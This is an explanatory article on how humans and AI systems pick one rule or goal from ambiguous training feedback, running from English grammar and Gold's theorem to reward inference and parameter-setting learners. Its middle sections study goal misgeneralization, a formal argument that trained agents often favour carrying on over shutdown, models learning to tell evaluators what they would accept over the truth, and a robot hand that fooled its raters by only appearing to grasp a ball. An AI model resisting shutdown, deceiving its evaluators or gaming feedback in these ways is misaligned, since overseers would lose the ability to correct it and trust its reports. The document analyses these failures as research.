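# How learning systems settle on one rule from ambiguous feedback

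## What does it mean for a learner to settle on a specification?

The specification of a learning system is the rule, goal or value that describes what the system does across all inputs, including those that were not in its training. The examples, corrections or rewards a learner receives usually fit several rules, but on new cases the learner often behaves as if it had picked one of them. When it does so consistently, it has settled on a specification. Children do this when they learn a language. Neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, do it less reliably. Linguists discuss the problem of ambiguous feedback as the poverty of the stimulus. Machine learning researchers have studied parts of it under names such as underspecification, shortcut learning and goal misgeneralization.

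The word "specification" also has two related uses. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of policy briefs from a research centre at Georgetown University, uses it for the task of conveying to a system what its designers want. Some developers use it for a published document that states how a model should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one such document and concedes that the company's models do not yet fully follow it. It lists several reasons, including that no training process covers every case, and that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. A written specification records what the developer intends, which can differ from the specification the trained model has adopted.

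The specification a learner settles on is also a fact about its behaviour. Attributing a specification to a system doesn't assume that the system contains a sentence stating the rule. Most English speakers form questions correctly without being able to state the rule they follow. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) treat goals the same way in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They define a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view the behaviour as performing that task well. Several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour, and the definition doesn't require the system to represent the goal internally or want to pursue it.

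### Two rules for English questions

The standard example comes from English grammar. To turn "The zebra does chuckle" into a yes-or-no question, a speaker moves the auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does", "can" or "has") to the front: "Does the zebra chuckle?" The speaker has to choose which auxiliary to move only when the sentence has more than one, and two simple rules could determine that choice. The linear rule moves the auxiliary that comes first in the sentence. The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, wherever it appears, so it depends on how the words group into phrases and clauses.

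Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, illustrate the difference with two sentences:

| Statement | Question under the linear rule | Question under the hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

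In the statement about the dogs, the main auxiliary "does" is also the first one, so the rules agree. In the statement about singing, a relative clause with its own auxiliary ("who doesn't sing") comes between the subject and its verb, so the linear rule picks "doesn't" and produces a sentence no English speaker would accept.

A learner trained only on questions like the one about the dogs has received ambiguous feedback, meaning training signals that two or more specifications satisfy equally well. "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" is a distinguishing input, one on which two candidate specifications call for different behaviour. Whether an input is distinguishing depends on which candidates are being compared. A third rule, "move the last auxiliary", gives the same output as the hierarchical rule on this sentence, so the sentence doesn't distinguish between them. On the sentence about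 the dogs, the third rule gives "Do my unicorn does move the dogs that wait?", so that sentence is enough to eliminate the third rule even though it can't separate the linear rule from the hierarchical one.

According to *How poor is the stimulus?* (Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues, 2023), nearly all naturally occurring yes-or-no questions fit both the linear and the hierarchical rule, yet children reliably favour the hierarchical one, with occasional errors that fit the linear rule. The linguist Noam Chomsky concluded that humans must have an innate leaning towards hierarchical rules, but this remains disputed. Some critics doubt that sentences that distinguish the two rules are as rare as he supposed. Others propose that a general preference for simplicity, or statistical patterns in what children hear, could explain why children favour the hierarchical rule. Children may also pick up indirect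 evidence from other constructions that English sentences have a hierarchical structure.

### Counting the rules that fit

Question formation makes the problem look like a choice between two options. In general there are far more. Suppose that a learner has to give a yes-or-no answer to each of a fixed list of cases, for example whether a string of words is an acceptable English question, and that training supplies the correct answer for all but ten of them. Count as a rule any complete assignment of answers to the list. Every rule that fits the training data gives the same answers on the cases seen, but each of the ten unseen cases can go either way independently of the others. The number of rules that fit perfectly is therefore

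2 × 2 × … × 2 (ten times) = 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

A vote among these rules would not help, because on any unseen case 512 of them output yes and 512 output no. Observing one more case leaves 512 rules, and observing another leaves 256. Observation alone narrows them to a single rule only when no unseen cases remain, and then there is nothing to generalize to.

When several rules fit a learner's data, whatever makes it prefer one of them is called its inductive bias. "Bias" is a neutral term here. Gordon and desJardins quote an early definition by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 described bias as any basis for choosing between generalizations "other than strict consistency with the instances". In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) give the example of a learner that is shown a blue triangle and told it is a "blick". A learner that prefers generalizations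 about shape will conclude that "blick" means triangle, and one that prefers generalizations about colour will conclude that it means a blue thing. Both conclusions fit the evidence, so neither learner has made a mistake.

A strong inductive bias can let a learner generalize widely from little evidence. If a learner considers only the linear and the hierarchical rule, a single sentence that distinguishes them is enough to choose one, and that rule then determines the form of an unlimited number of questions the learner has never heard. But if the right rule is not among the candidates, the learner can never reach it.

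### In-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs

A distribution here means how often different kinds of input occur. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the common usage, in which an evaluation is in-distribution when its data are consistent with the training distribution and out-of-distribution when they come from a different one.

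The distinction matters because developers traditionally check a trained system on held-out examples, which are new to the system but of the same kinds as its training data. If two rules agree on data of those kinds, the check cannot show which one the system follows. In the question-formation task that Qin and colleagues use, a system that follows the linear rule scores 100% on in-distribution questions and 0% on the out-of-distribution set, where every question separates the rules. Picking up the wrong rule in this way is usually called *shortcut learning*. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data like the training data and fail on out-of-distribution tests. The problem also occurs outside toy grammars. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that in computer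 vision, medical imaging, clinical risk prediction and genomics, one training procedure can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data but behave very differently once in use.

However, an out-of-distribution input isn't always a distinguishing one. For example, the linear and hierarchical rules may agree on a sentence full of unfamiliar nouns. Distinguishing inputs can also occur in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" mostly produce the same route. A few training mazes have the cheese elsewhere, so they are both in-distribution and distinguishing.

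### How the learners learn

Research on this problem often studies two kinds of learner. Symbolic learners, which linguists use as models of children, choose among explicitly stated grammars. Neural networks compute their outputs using many adjustable numbers called weights, and nobody writes their rules down in advance.

Gradient descent is the standard way to adjust the weights. Training begins with random weights. The training program runs the network on some examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss, changes every weight slightly in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. No step compares candidate rules. Shah and colleagues point out that two settings of the weights can both perform well on the training data but differ on later inputs,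 and that which one training reaches depends on inductive biases and chance. The sources of chance include the initial weights and the order of the examples. A single number, the random seed, fixes both for a given run.

In reinforcement learning, the learner, or agent, acts in an environment, such as a maze, and receives a numerical reward for the results instead of being shown correct answers. Its policy is how it chooses an action in each situation, and its return is the total reward it collects, usually with later rewards counting for less. Training changes the policy to increase the average return. A mouse that reaches cheese in the corner of a maze gets the same reward whether it was heading for the cheese or for the corner.

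Developers commonly train language models, networks that predict and produce text, in stages. They first pretrain a network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, over a large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset aimed at a particular behaviour. For example, Yedetore and colleagues pretrained networks on part of a 9.6-million-word corpus of speech addressed to children, keeping the rest for checks, and then trained them further on 10,870 pairs of a statement and its corresponding question. Preferences a network acquires in pretraining carry over into fine-tuning, so the same fine-tuning data can lead to different rules depending on the pretraining.

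Linguists and engineers use the word "parameter" differently. In linguistics, a parameter is a discrete, usually binary choice that a learner of a grammar has to make, such as whether verbs come before their objects, as in English, or after them, as in Japanese. A theory of grammar might posit a few dozen parameters, each with consequences a linguist can describe. Engineers use the word for a single weight. When Shah and colleagues mention a language model with 280 billion parameters, they are counting weights, most of which have no meaning that anyone could state individually. The terms "grammatical parameter" and "weight" distinguish the two senses.

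### Sparse, mixed and conflicting feedback

Feedback can fall short of determining a rule in several ways, and the remedies differ.

Feedback is sparse when it contains too few inputs that distinguish between the candidate rules, even if the total amount of feedback is enormous. *Coloring the Blank Slate* (2022) describes a search for such inputs among pairs of adjacent statements and questions in the pretraining text of the language model mT5. None of the pairs found distinguished the linear rule from the hierarchical one, and a rough calculation put the expected number of distinguishing examples at about two. The mouse example has a milder version of this problem. If the cheese is rarely away from the corner, an agent that always runs to the corner loses very little reward on average, so training puts little pressure on it to change. More feedback helps here, as long as it includes distinguishing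 inputs.

Mixed feedback comes from sources that follow different rules. Suppose a developer pays two annotators to write training examples. One handles every sentence about unicorns and forms questions by the linear rule, while the other handles every sentence about newts and uses the hierarchical rule. No sentence has two incompatible answers, so at least one rule fits all the data, namely to use the linear rule for unicorns and the hierarchical rule for newts. But if the unicorn sentences also happen to be shorter, a rule based on length fits just as well, and the data don't determine how to handle a sentence about zebras. More examples from the same two annotators on the same two animals would not change this.

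Feedback conflicts when it makes incompatible demands on the same input. For example, two annotators might grade questions formed from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", with one approving only the version that begins with "Does" and the other only the version that begins with "Doesn't". Unlike sparse feedback, which too many rules fit, this feedback fits no rule that gives one output per input. The learner has to side with one annotator, alternate, or find another cue that predicts who is grading. A similar problem arises when a finished model is in use, because instructions from its developer, a business that builds on it and the user may clash. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks these sources by authority in its Chain of Command. The ranking specifies which instructions take precedence, but the model still has to learn it from training examples, which can themselves be sparse.

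### Commitment, blends and patchworks

A learner with imperfect feedback may not settle on any of the rules an observer had in mind. The clearest outcome is commitment, in which the learner applies one rule consistently to distinguishing inputs, whether or not it is the intended rule. Qin and colleagues count a network as committed if its accuracy on these inputs is above 95% or below 5%, because a network that gets nearly all of them wrong in the same way is following the linear rule as consistently as a network that gets nearly all of them right is following the hierarchical one.

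Other systems learn a blend of the candidates, or a rule that depends on context. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a simple game where it gained reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. It could also collect shields, which protected it from the monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around, so shields were useful. In tests of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields worthless. It still collected shields when it could have been collecting apples, though less consistently than an agent that always preferred shields would have. Its behaviour lay between "always prefer shields" and the intended "prefer shields while there are monsters". Since the intended rule itself depends on context, a learned rule that does so isn't necessarily a failure, but the behaviour has to change with the right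 feature of the situation.

The remaining outcome is a patchwork of local heuristics that together cover the training data but don't amount to a general rule. A network might front "does" after some nouns and the first auxiliary after others. Yedetore and colleagues found something like this in networks trained on child-directed speech, whose questions depended partly on word order and partly on the specific words in the sentence. A consistent rule that depends on context, a patchwork, and plain guessing can all produce a score of 50% on inputs that distinguish the rules, so the score is hard to interpret without looking at the individual answers.

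The boundaries between these outcomes are not sharp. In the counting example, any complete table of answers was a rule, so even the messiest patchwork is one of the 1,024 rules, and every system that answers consistently has committed to one. Saying that a system has committed to a rule is informative only relative to a short list of candidate rules that people can state briefly and use to predict answers they have not yet observed. The claim also depends on which inputs have been tested. A network that forms every tested question by the hierarchical rule may still depart from it on an untested type of sentence.

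## How much can feedback determine by itself?

A learner that treats every rule fitting its data as equally good can't generalize to unseen cases, as the count of 1,024 rules showed. Real learners consider fewer rules and may receive far more data. Several formal results, first for languages and later for goals, establish what a learner can identify under these conditions.

The simplest result is that feedback may not determine the right rule by a fixed deadline. Suppose only two languages are possible, they share some sentences, and the learner must name the right one after a million sentences. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, points out that a speaker can defeat any learner by using only shared sentences until the deadline, then continuing in whichever language the learner didn't name.

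### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a model of language learning with no time limit on the learner. A language in this model is a set of sentences, and the learner hears an endless sequence of sentences from one language. The sentences can come in any order and repeat, but each sentence of the language must appear at least once. After every sentence the learner guesses which language it is hearing. It identifies the language in the limit if all its guesses are correct from some point on, although it need not know that it has reached that point. To learn a class of languages, the learner must identify every language in the class in this way, whatever sequence it hears.

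Gold proved that no learner can learn a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. The reason shows up in a small example with the sentences "The dog is tired", "The dog is very tired", "The dog is very very tired" and so on. For each number n, one language allows "very" at most n times. One more language allows it any number of times.

The speaker starts with sentences that contain at most one "very" and repeats them until the learner guesses that the limit is one. The speaker then adds the sentence with two, waits for the learner to guess that the limit is two, adds the sentence with three, and so on. If the learner never guesses the current limit, the speaker repeats the same sentences forever, and the learner fails on the language with that limit. If the learner guesses every limit, it changes its guess infinitely often. The sequence then contains every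 sentence of the unlimited language, so the learner fails on that language because it never settles on it.

The same method works for any class of the kind Gold described. The speaker lists the sentences of the infinite language in some order, then uses the first sentence as one language, the first two as the next, the first three as the next, and so on. Each of these languages is finite, so it belongs to the class.

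The difficulty in the "very" example arises because the languages are nested inside one another. The theorem doesn't depend on how complicated the languages are, or simply on how many there are. Johnson notes that a learner can easily learn an infinite class if no two of its languages share a sentence, because the first sentence it hears identifies the language. In the "very" example, a learner that always guesses exactly the set of sentences it has heard so far learns every finite language, and one that always guesses the unlimited language is right about that one. No learner can learn all the finite languages and the unlimited one, however good its memory or sensible its biases.

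Corrections would remove the difficulty. If a teacher tells the learner that "The dog is very very very tired" is not in the language, the learner can rule out the language that allows any number of "very"s and every language with a limit above two. With enough sentences labelled as in or out of the language, the learner can find the right language by always guessing the first one on a numbered list of candidates that fits the labels so far. Every wrong candidate ahead of the right one differs from it on some sentence, so the labels eventually rule out that candidate.

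### The subset problem

Children seem to receive few corrections to their grammar, though how many they receive and use is disputed. To use Johnson's example, suppose a child learning English guesses a language that contains all of English plus sentences such as "Kicked Mary the boy". Everything the child hears fits this guess, because every English sentence is also in the larger language. This is called the subset problem, and it arises even when the child is choosing between only two languages.

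In the 1980s, the computer scientist Robert Berwick proposed a remedy that linguists call the Subset Principle. A learner should never guess a language if a smaller one contained within it also fits the evidence. The learner will eventually hear a sentence that falls outside a guess that is too small, and can then expand it, but may never encounter a counterexample to a guess that is too large.

The principle of choosing the smallest language that fits the data is an inductive bias, and how well it works depends on which languages are candidates. If every finite language is a candidate, the smallest one that fits is always the list of sentences heard so far, so the learner memorizes and never generalizes. The principle works better with a restricted set of grammars, such as those that a few grammatical parameters can generate. It doesn't help a child choose between the linear and hierarchical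 rules for English questions, because each rule produces questions that the other doesn't, so neither language contains the other. A child who adopted the linear rule could discover the mistake from ordinary speech if sentences that distinguish the two rules came up often enough.

### Evidence from missing sentences

A learner can also treat the absence of a kind of sentence as evidence, which is usually called indirect negative evidence. A child who believes that English allows "Kicked Mary the boy" should expect to hear sentences like it. If the child hears none for months, the belief becomes less plausible, even though nobody has corrected the child.

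Probability makes this precise. Return to the dog, and compare a limit of two with a limit of three. The first language has three sentences and the second has four. Suppose that speakers choose independently and with equal probability among the sentences their language allows. Each sentence with two or fewer repetitions then has probability 1/3 under the smaller language and 1/4 under the larger one. If the learner hears ten sentences and none contains three repetitions, the evidence favours the smaller language by

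(1/3)¹⁰ ÷ (1/4)¹⁰ = (4/3)¹⁰ ≈ 18 to 1.

After twenty such sentences, the ratio is about 315 to 1. The smaller language gains because it assigns more probability to what the learner heard. The calculation gives the learner no built-in preference for small languages.

The learner needs many more sentences when the missing sentence would be rare anyway. If speakers of the larger language used three repetitions only once in a thousand sentences, with the other three sentences equally common, the learner would need about 2,900 sentences to reach the same 18 to 1. That is still feasible for a child, as Johnson cites an estimate that children acquire their language after about 4.28 million sentences. A construction that speakers use once in a million sentences would appear about four times on average in that many, with around a 1.4% chance of not appearing at all.

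Philosophers such as Jesse Prinz and Fiona Cowie offer indirect negative evidence as an answer to Gold. Johnson replies that it answers the subset problem but not Gold's theorem, which already covers every possible learner, including those that notice missing sentences. The reply seems right, but it also shows how demanding Gold's criterion is. The speaker in the proof withholds longer sentences until the learner has made a particular guess. A speaker who drew sentences at random with fixed probabilities would not keep withholding them. So probabilistic learners can do better than the theorem suggests only if they are not required to succeed on every possible sequence.

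Johnson argues that Gold's standard for learning has little to do with children. Gold's learner can take any finite amount of time and must cope with arbitrarily strange input, whereas a child learns from fairly normal input within a few years. A class of languages could meet either standard without meeting the other, so Gold's theorem doesn't establish that children need innate knowledge of grammar. It does show that no method of learning from positive examples works for every class of languages and every source of examples.

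Indirect negative evidence depends on an assumption about how the examples were chosen. If parents avoid a construction because they think it is too hard for a two-year-old, its absence is not evidence that it is ungrammatical.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

The corresponding problem for goals is to work out which reward function an agent is maximizing. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to do this from the agent's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that, without further assumptions, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. Every policy then has a return of zero, so no policy is better than the one the agent follows.

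Suppose an agent can move between two rooms, A and B, or stay where it is. An observer sees it go to B whenever it starts in A, and stay in B once it is there. At each step, the agent receives reward a if it ends up in room A and b if it ends up in room B. The observed behaviour is optimal whenever b is at least as large as a. That includes a = b = 0, which makes every policy optimal. Even if the observer assumes that the agent strictly prefers B, a and b could be 0 and 1, 0 and 10, or −7 and −3.

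Rewards can also look quite different and still lead to the same behaviour. In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described a family of changes, called potential-based shaping, that leave the optimal policies untouched. One assigns any number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s. For every move from a state s to a state s′, one then adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward, where γ is the discount factor, the amount by which each step's reward counts for less than the one before. With γ = ½, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 4, the rewards in the two rooms change as follows:

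| Move | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | ½ × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 1 | ½ × 4 − 0 = 2 | 3 |
| Stay in B | 1 | ½ × 4 − 4 = −2 | −1 |
| B to A | 0 | ½ × 0 − 4 = −4 | −4 |

The best policy is the same under the new reward, even though the agent now gets −1 for each step it stays in B. Staying there forever has a return of −1 − ½ − ¼ − … = −2, while leaving for A and coming straight back has a return of −3. An agent that starts in A gets 2 by going to B and staying, and 0 by remaining in A. In general, the best policy doesn't change because the potential that one step adds for arriving in a room is subtracted again on the next step, after discounting. Along any path, only −Φ of the starting state is left, and that is the same for every policy.

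This kind of ambiguity is mostly harmless, because an agent that optimizes either version will behave equally well in any layout of rooms, as long as the discount factor stays the same. The choice between (0, 1) and (0, 10) can matter much more. Suppose a third room, C, has a reward of 5, but its door was locked while the observer was watching. Once someone opens the door, an agent that values B at 1 will move to C, and an agent that values B at 10 will stay in B. The open door is a distinguishing input, and no amount of watching the agent with the door locked would have shown which value it had.

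So far the observer has assumed that the agent acts optimally, which people often don't. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) dropped that assumption. They describe behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into actions, whether well or badly. Three different pairs of reward function and planner would produce the same behaviour in the two rooms. The agent might like B and plan competently. It might dislike B and plan so badly that it always picks the worst available action. Or it might have no preferences and a planner that outputs "go to B and stay".

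Choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward may not recover a person's true preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the pair. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. A few more lines turn a program for the behaviour into a planner that ignores its reward, and setting the reward to zero adds almost no length. This empty explanation is therefore close to the simplest possible. The true account of the person's preferences and errors may well be longer, since it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are errors. Swapping a competent planner with one reward for an incompetent planner with the opposite reward also adds very little length.

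Simplicity alone therefore can't separate preferences from mistakes, even for one person. Other assumptions may help. For example, an observer who assumes that people usually succeed at easy tasks can reject the planner that always picks the worst action. But that assumption can't come from the behaviour it is used to interpret.

### Goals that fit the training

Unlike this observer, a developer chose the reward, but may not know which goal the agent has learned from it. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the *training-compatible goal set* as the set of all reward functions under which the trained agent's action is best in each state it visited during training. They assume that learning a goal amounts to learning a reward function from this set, which need not be the one the developer used.

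In the rooms example, if the door to C was locked throughout training, the set contains every reward function in which b is at least as large as a, whatever the value of C. Krakovna and Kramar's own example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training the coin is always at the end of the level, so the set includes both rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end.

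They then ask what an agent would do if its goal were drawn at random from this set. Suppose it encounters a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on, and carrying on gives access to n states that it can keep revisiting. Take any compatible goal under which shutting down is best. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the n states doesn't affect training, since the agent visited neither. After the swap, carrying on is better, because the agent can collect the large reward repeatedly but can shut down only once. Each of the n possible swaps gives a different goal. For every goal under which shutting down is best, there are therefore at least n under which carrying on is best, so carrying on is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, or three quarters if there are three such states.

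This likelihood depends on the assumption that every compatible goal is equally probable. Krakovna and Kramar list that assumption among their simplifications, along with non-negative rewards, a high discount factor and a new situation from which the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. A training process that favoured some goals over others could make the likelihood much higher or lower.

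### The 2026 definition and lemma

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines this ambiguity in general terms. It models an environment as a diagram of causes and effects that includes the agent's decisions and a training objective. A distribution specifies how the variables in the environment behave, so locking the door to room C gives one distribution and opening it gives another. A training environment is *ambiguous* between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies on every training distribution.

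This condition is stricter than fitting the observed behaviour. With the door locked, the rewards (0, 1) and (0, 10) have the same single optimal policy, so the environment is ambiguous between them. It isn't ambiguous between (0, 1) and the zero reward, because every policy is optimal under the zero reward.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues an unintended objective after conditions change. One lemma gives three conditions under which a training strategy, meaning the objective, the data collection method and the learning algorithm together, may produce such an agent. First, the strategy may output any agent that is optimal on the training distributions. Second, the environment is ambiguous between the intended objective and another one. Third, on some new distribution, every policy that is best for the other objective is very bad for the intended one.

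The proof uses an agent that optimizes the other objective everywhere. The two objectives have the same optimal policies on the training distributions, so this agent is also optimal for the intended objective there, and training may output it. On the new distribution, it does very badly by the intended objective.

Friedl and colleagues focus mainly on honesty. In one of their examples, developers train a model to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, "predict whether the code is correct" and "predict what the engineer would say" are both optimal in training. They differ on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to this kind of case and prove that correct feedback can't guarantee an honest model if the evaluator would make mistakes outside training and the training strategy is indifferent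 between all agents that perform optimally in training.

The word "may" in the lemma implies no particular probability, so the conclusion holds whether training goes wrong once in a billion runs or every time. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the premise that training is indifferent, meaning that it may output any optimal agent. Friedl and colleagues define this indifference partly by what developers know, which is that either of two optimal agents might result for all they can tell. Actual learning algorithms have inductive biases, and a sufficiently strong bias towards the intended goal would make the premise false. The paper's abstract is less carefully worded. It states that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, and doesn't mention indifference.

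The lemma also doesn't cover many cases that developers worry about. A few of the mouse's training mazes have cheese away from the corner, so the two goals have different optimal policies and the environment isn't ambiguous in the formal sense. Training may still produce a mouse that heads for the corner. The lemma assumes perfect optimization in training, but a slightly imperfect agent can have the wrong goal even when the environment isn't ambiguous.

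### What would narrow the choice

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, analyse when feedback from a human evaluator fully determines the goal. They assume that the evaluator's score is a sum over features of the behaviour, each weighted by how much the evaluator values it and how strongly they believe it is present.

For the mouse, let c be the value of reaching the cheese and k the value of reaching the corner. When the cheese is in the corner, a successful run has both features, and a score of 1 gives

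c + k = 1.

The solution could be c = 1 and k = 0, the reverse, or anything in between. More runs of this kind only repeat the same equation. But one run in which the mouse reaches cheese somewhere else and again scores 1 gives c = 1, so k must be 0. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about the observations span, in the sense of linear algebra, all the combinations of features possible in the environment. If cheese could never appear outside the corner, there would be no need to separate the two values.

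The result requires the developer to know what the evaluator believed about each observation. For example, a simulated robot hand earned approval by hovering in front of a ball because, on video, it appeared to be grasping the ball. The developer can credit the approval to grasping if they know about the illusion, but will otherwise reward hovering.

Inputs that distinguish the two rules are therefore useful only if the feedback on them is right. Friedl and colleagues prove that when an evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal for the training objective gives the evaluator's answer instead of the honest one. In the code example, a flawed program that the engineer marks as correct distinguishes the two rules, but the label rewards the wrong one. If nobody can label such programs reliably, the developer has no feedback that favours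 the honest rule. Whether the model learns the honest rule then depends on the inductive bias of the training process.

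## How does a learner that sets grammatical parameters reach one grammar?

In the early 1980s Noam Chomsky proposed that human biology rules out most of the grammars that would otherwise fit what a child hears. His framework, Principles and Parameters, divides syntax into two parts. The principles are the same in every human language, so a child doesn't have to learn them. The parameters are a finite set of choices, often compared to switches, which the child sets from experience. One of the principles, according to Chomsky, is that grammatical rules depend on phrase structure, so on this view a child never considers the linear rule for English questions.

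Linguists usually treat the order of verbs and objects as part of a broader grammatical parameter called head direction. The head is the word that determines what kind of phrase it is in, and the complement completes the phrase. English puts the head first, as with the verb in "ate an ice-cream" and the preposition in "with envy". Japanese puts it last in both kinds of phrase. If one parameter controls the order in every kind of phrase, a child who has worked out where verbs go already knows where prepositions go.

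Another grammatical parameter determines whether a language allows null subjects. An Italian speaker can say "parla" to mean "she speaks", but "speaks" is not a complete English sentence. English requires a subject even when it refers to nothing, as in "It is going to rain". The Chinese equivalent translates literally as "will rain".

With n binary grammatical parameters there are 2ⁿ possible grammars, so 30 parameters give 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824. Sakas (2000) points out in *Modeling the Effect of Cross-Language Ambiguity on Human Syntax Acquisition* that the child only has to find 30 values. Gold's theorem doesn't rule out learning here, because it concerns infinite classes of languages. Finding the right values is difficult because sentences don't come labelled with the settings that produced them, and many sentences fit several combinations. Linguists have proposed several procedures that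 a child might use to find the right combination in a few years.

### The Triggering Learning Algorithm

In 1994 Edward Gibson and Kenneth Wexler described a learner that holds one grammar at a time and changes it only when it runs into trouble. Niyogi and Berwick (1996), in *A language learning model for finite parameter spaces*, set out the procedure in four steps:

1. Start with a random setting for every grammatical parameter.
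2. Listen to a sentence.
3. If the current grammar can parse the sentence, meaning assign it a structure, keep the grammar and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, pick one grammatical parameter at random and flip it. Keep the change if the new grammar can parse the sentence, and undo it if not. Go back to step 2.

A trigger is a sentence that causes a lasting change in step 4. The learner doesn't have to remember earlier sentences, and it changes at most one setting at a time. Gibson and Wexler wanted this limit because a child's speech doesn't suddenly change completely.

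They tried the procedure on three grammatical parameters. One determines whether the subject comes before or after the rest of the clause, another whether the object comes before or after the verb, and the third whether the language is verb-second, like German. In the main clauses of a verb-second language, the verb or auxiliary moves to second position, after whichever phrase comes first.

These choices give 2³ = 8 grammars. If the child is learning English, it hears 12 patterns of simple sentence, six of which begin with an adverb. The table shows how many of these patterns each grammar can parse.

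| Basic word order | Not verb-second | Verb-second |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb–object | 12 (English) | 6 |
| Subject–object–verb | 2 | 3 |
| Verb–object–subject | 0 | 6 |
| Object–verb–subject | 0 | 3 |

Consider a learner that starts with verb–object–subject order and the verb-second setting. It can parse "John ate an ice-cream", because the verb is in second position and any phrase, including the subject, may come first. The same goes for the other five English patterns without an adverb. "Quickly John ate an ice-cream" puts the verb third, so the learner can't parse it and tries a change. There are three it could make:

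- Turning off verb-second would give "Quickly ate an ice-cream John".
- Putting subjects first would give "Quickly ate John an ice-cream".
- Putting objects before verbs would still leave "ate" straight after "quickly", because the language would still be verb-second.

None of these matches the sentence, so the learner undoes whichever change it tries. The same happens with every other English sentence that begins with an adverb. The learner is at a local maximum, a wrong grammar that no single change improves. English is two changes away, and the learner can make only one at a time.

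### The Markov-chain analysis

The learner's next grammar depends only on its current grammar, the next sentence and a random choice. Niyogi and Berwick therefore model it as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities and no memory of how it reached its current state. Each grammar is a state. If there are n grammatical parameters, and grammars i and k differ in exactly one of them, the probability of moving from i to k after one sentence is

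P(i → k) = (1/n) × (the probability of hearing a sentence that k can parse and i cannot).

For example, a verb-second grammar with subject–object–verb order can't parse "Peter gave John an ice-cream", but its neighbour with subject–verb–object order can. Three of the 12 English patterns separate the two grammars in this way. If all the patterns are equally common, the probability that the learner moves from the first grammar to the second is 1/3 × 3/12 = 1/12.

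A set of states is closed if a learner that enters it can't leave. Niyogi and Berwick prove that the learner is certain to reach the target grammar, wherever it starts, if and only if every closed set contains the target. The local maximum is a closed set of one state that doesn't contain English, so the learner isn't certain to reach English from every starting state.

The analysis also corrected Gibson and Wexler's list of failures. They had looked for starting grammars from which no sequence of triggers leads to the target, and found six pairs of start and target. Berwick and Niyogi (1996), in *Learning from Triggers*, point out that a learner can also fail when some sequence leads to the target, because it may take a different path. Suppose a learner starts with verb–object–subject order and no verb-second, and hears "John ate an ice-cream". It reaches English if it switches the position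 of the subject. It can also parse the sentence by turning on verb-second, but then it is stuck at the local maximum. Of the 56 possible pairs of different start and target grammars, 12 can end in failure.

Gibson and Wexler suggested that children start with verb-second off and can't turn it on until they are older. All the closed traps are verb-second grammars, so this delay gives the learner time to reach English before it can enter one. But a learner that starts with object–verb–subject order might still have that order when the restriction ends, and could then fall into the trap. A longer delay makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

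Another remedy is to drop the check on whether a new grammar is better than the old one. Berwick and Niyogi found that a learner that moves to a random neighbouring grammar whenever its current one fails on a sentence never gets stuck in this space and usually learns faster. A learner that keeps the check but can change several settings at once also avoids getting stuck. With eight grammars, a learner moving at random soon reaches the right one. With 30 grammatical parameters, a learner that picked a new grammar at random after every failure would need over a billion picks on average to find the right one. Berwick and Niyogi acknowledge that they don't know how learning time grows with the number of parameters, and that exponential growth would make such a learner implausible as a model of a child.

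Errors in the input cause trouble for all these learners. A child who has reached the right grammar may hear a slip of the tongue and change a correct setting because of it. Gibson and Wexler proposed that the child should attend only to frequent kinds of sentence, but Niyogi and Berwick object that a learner with no memory cannot know which kinds are frequent.

### Cues in a fixed order

Elan Dresher and Jonathan Kaye proposed a learner in 1990 to model how children learn word stress. For each grammatical parameter, the learner has a cue, which is a pattern in the data that reveals the setting, and a default setting that it keeps unless the cue appears. It sets the parameters in a fixed order because it can interpret some cues only after it has set earlier parameters.

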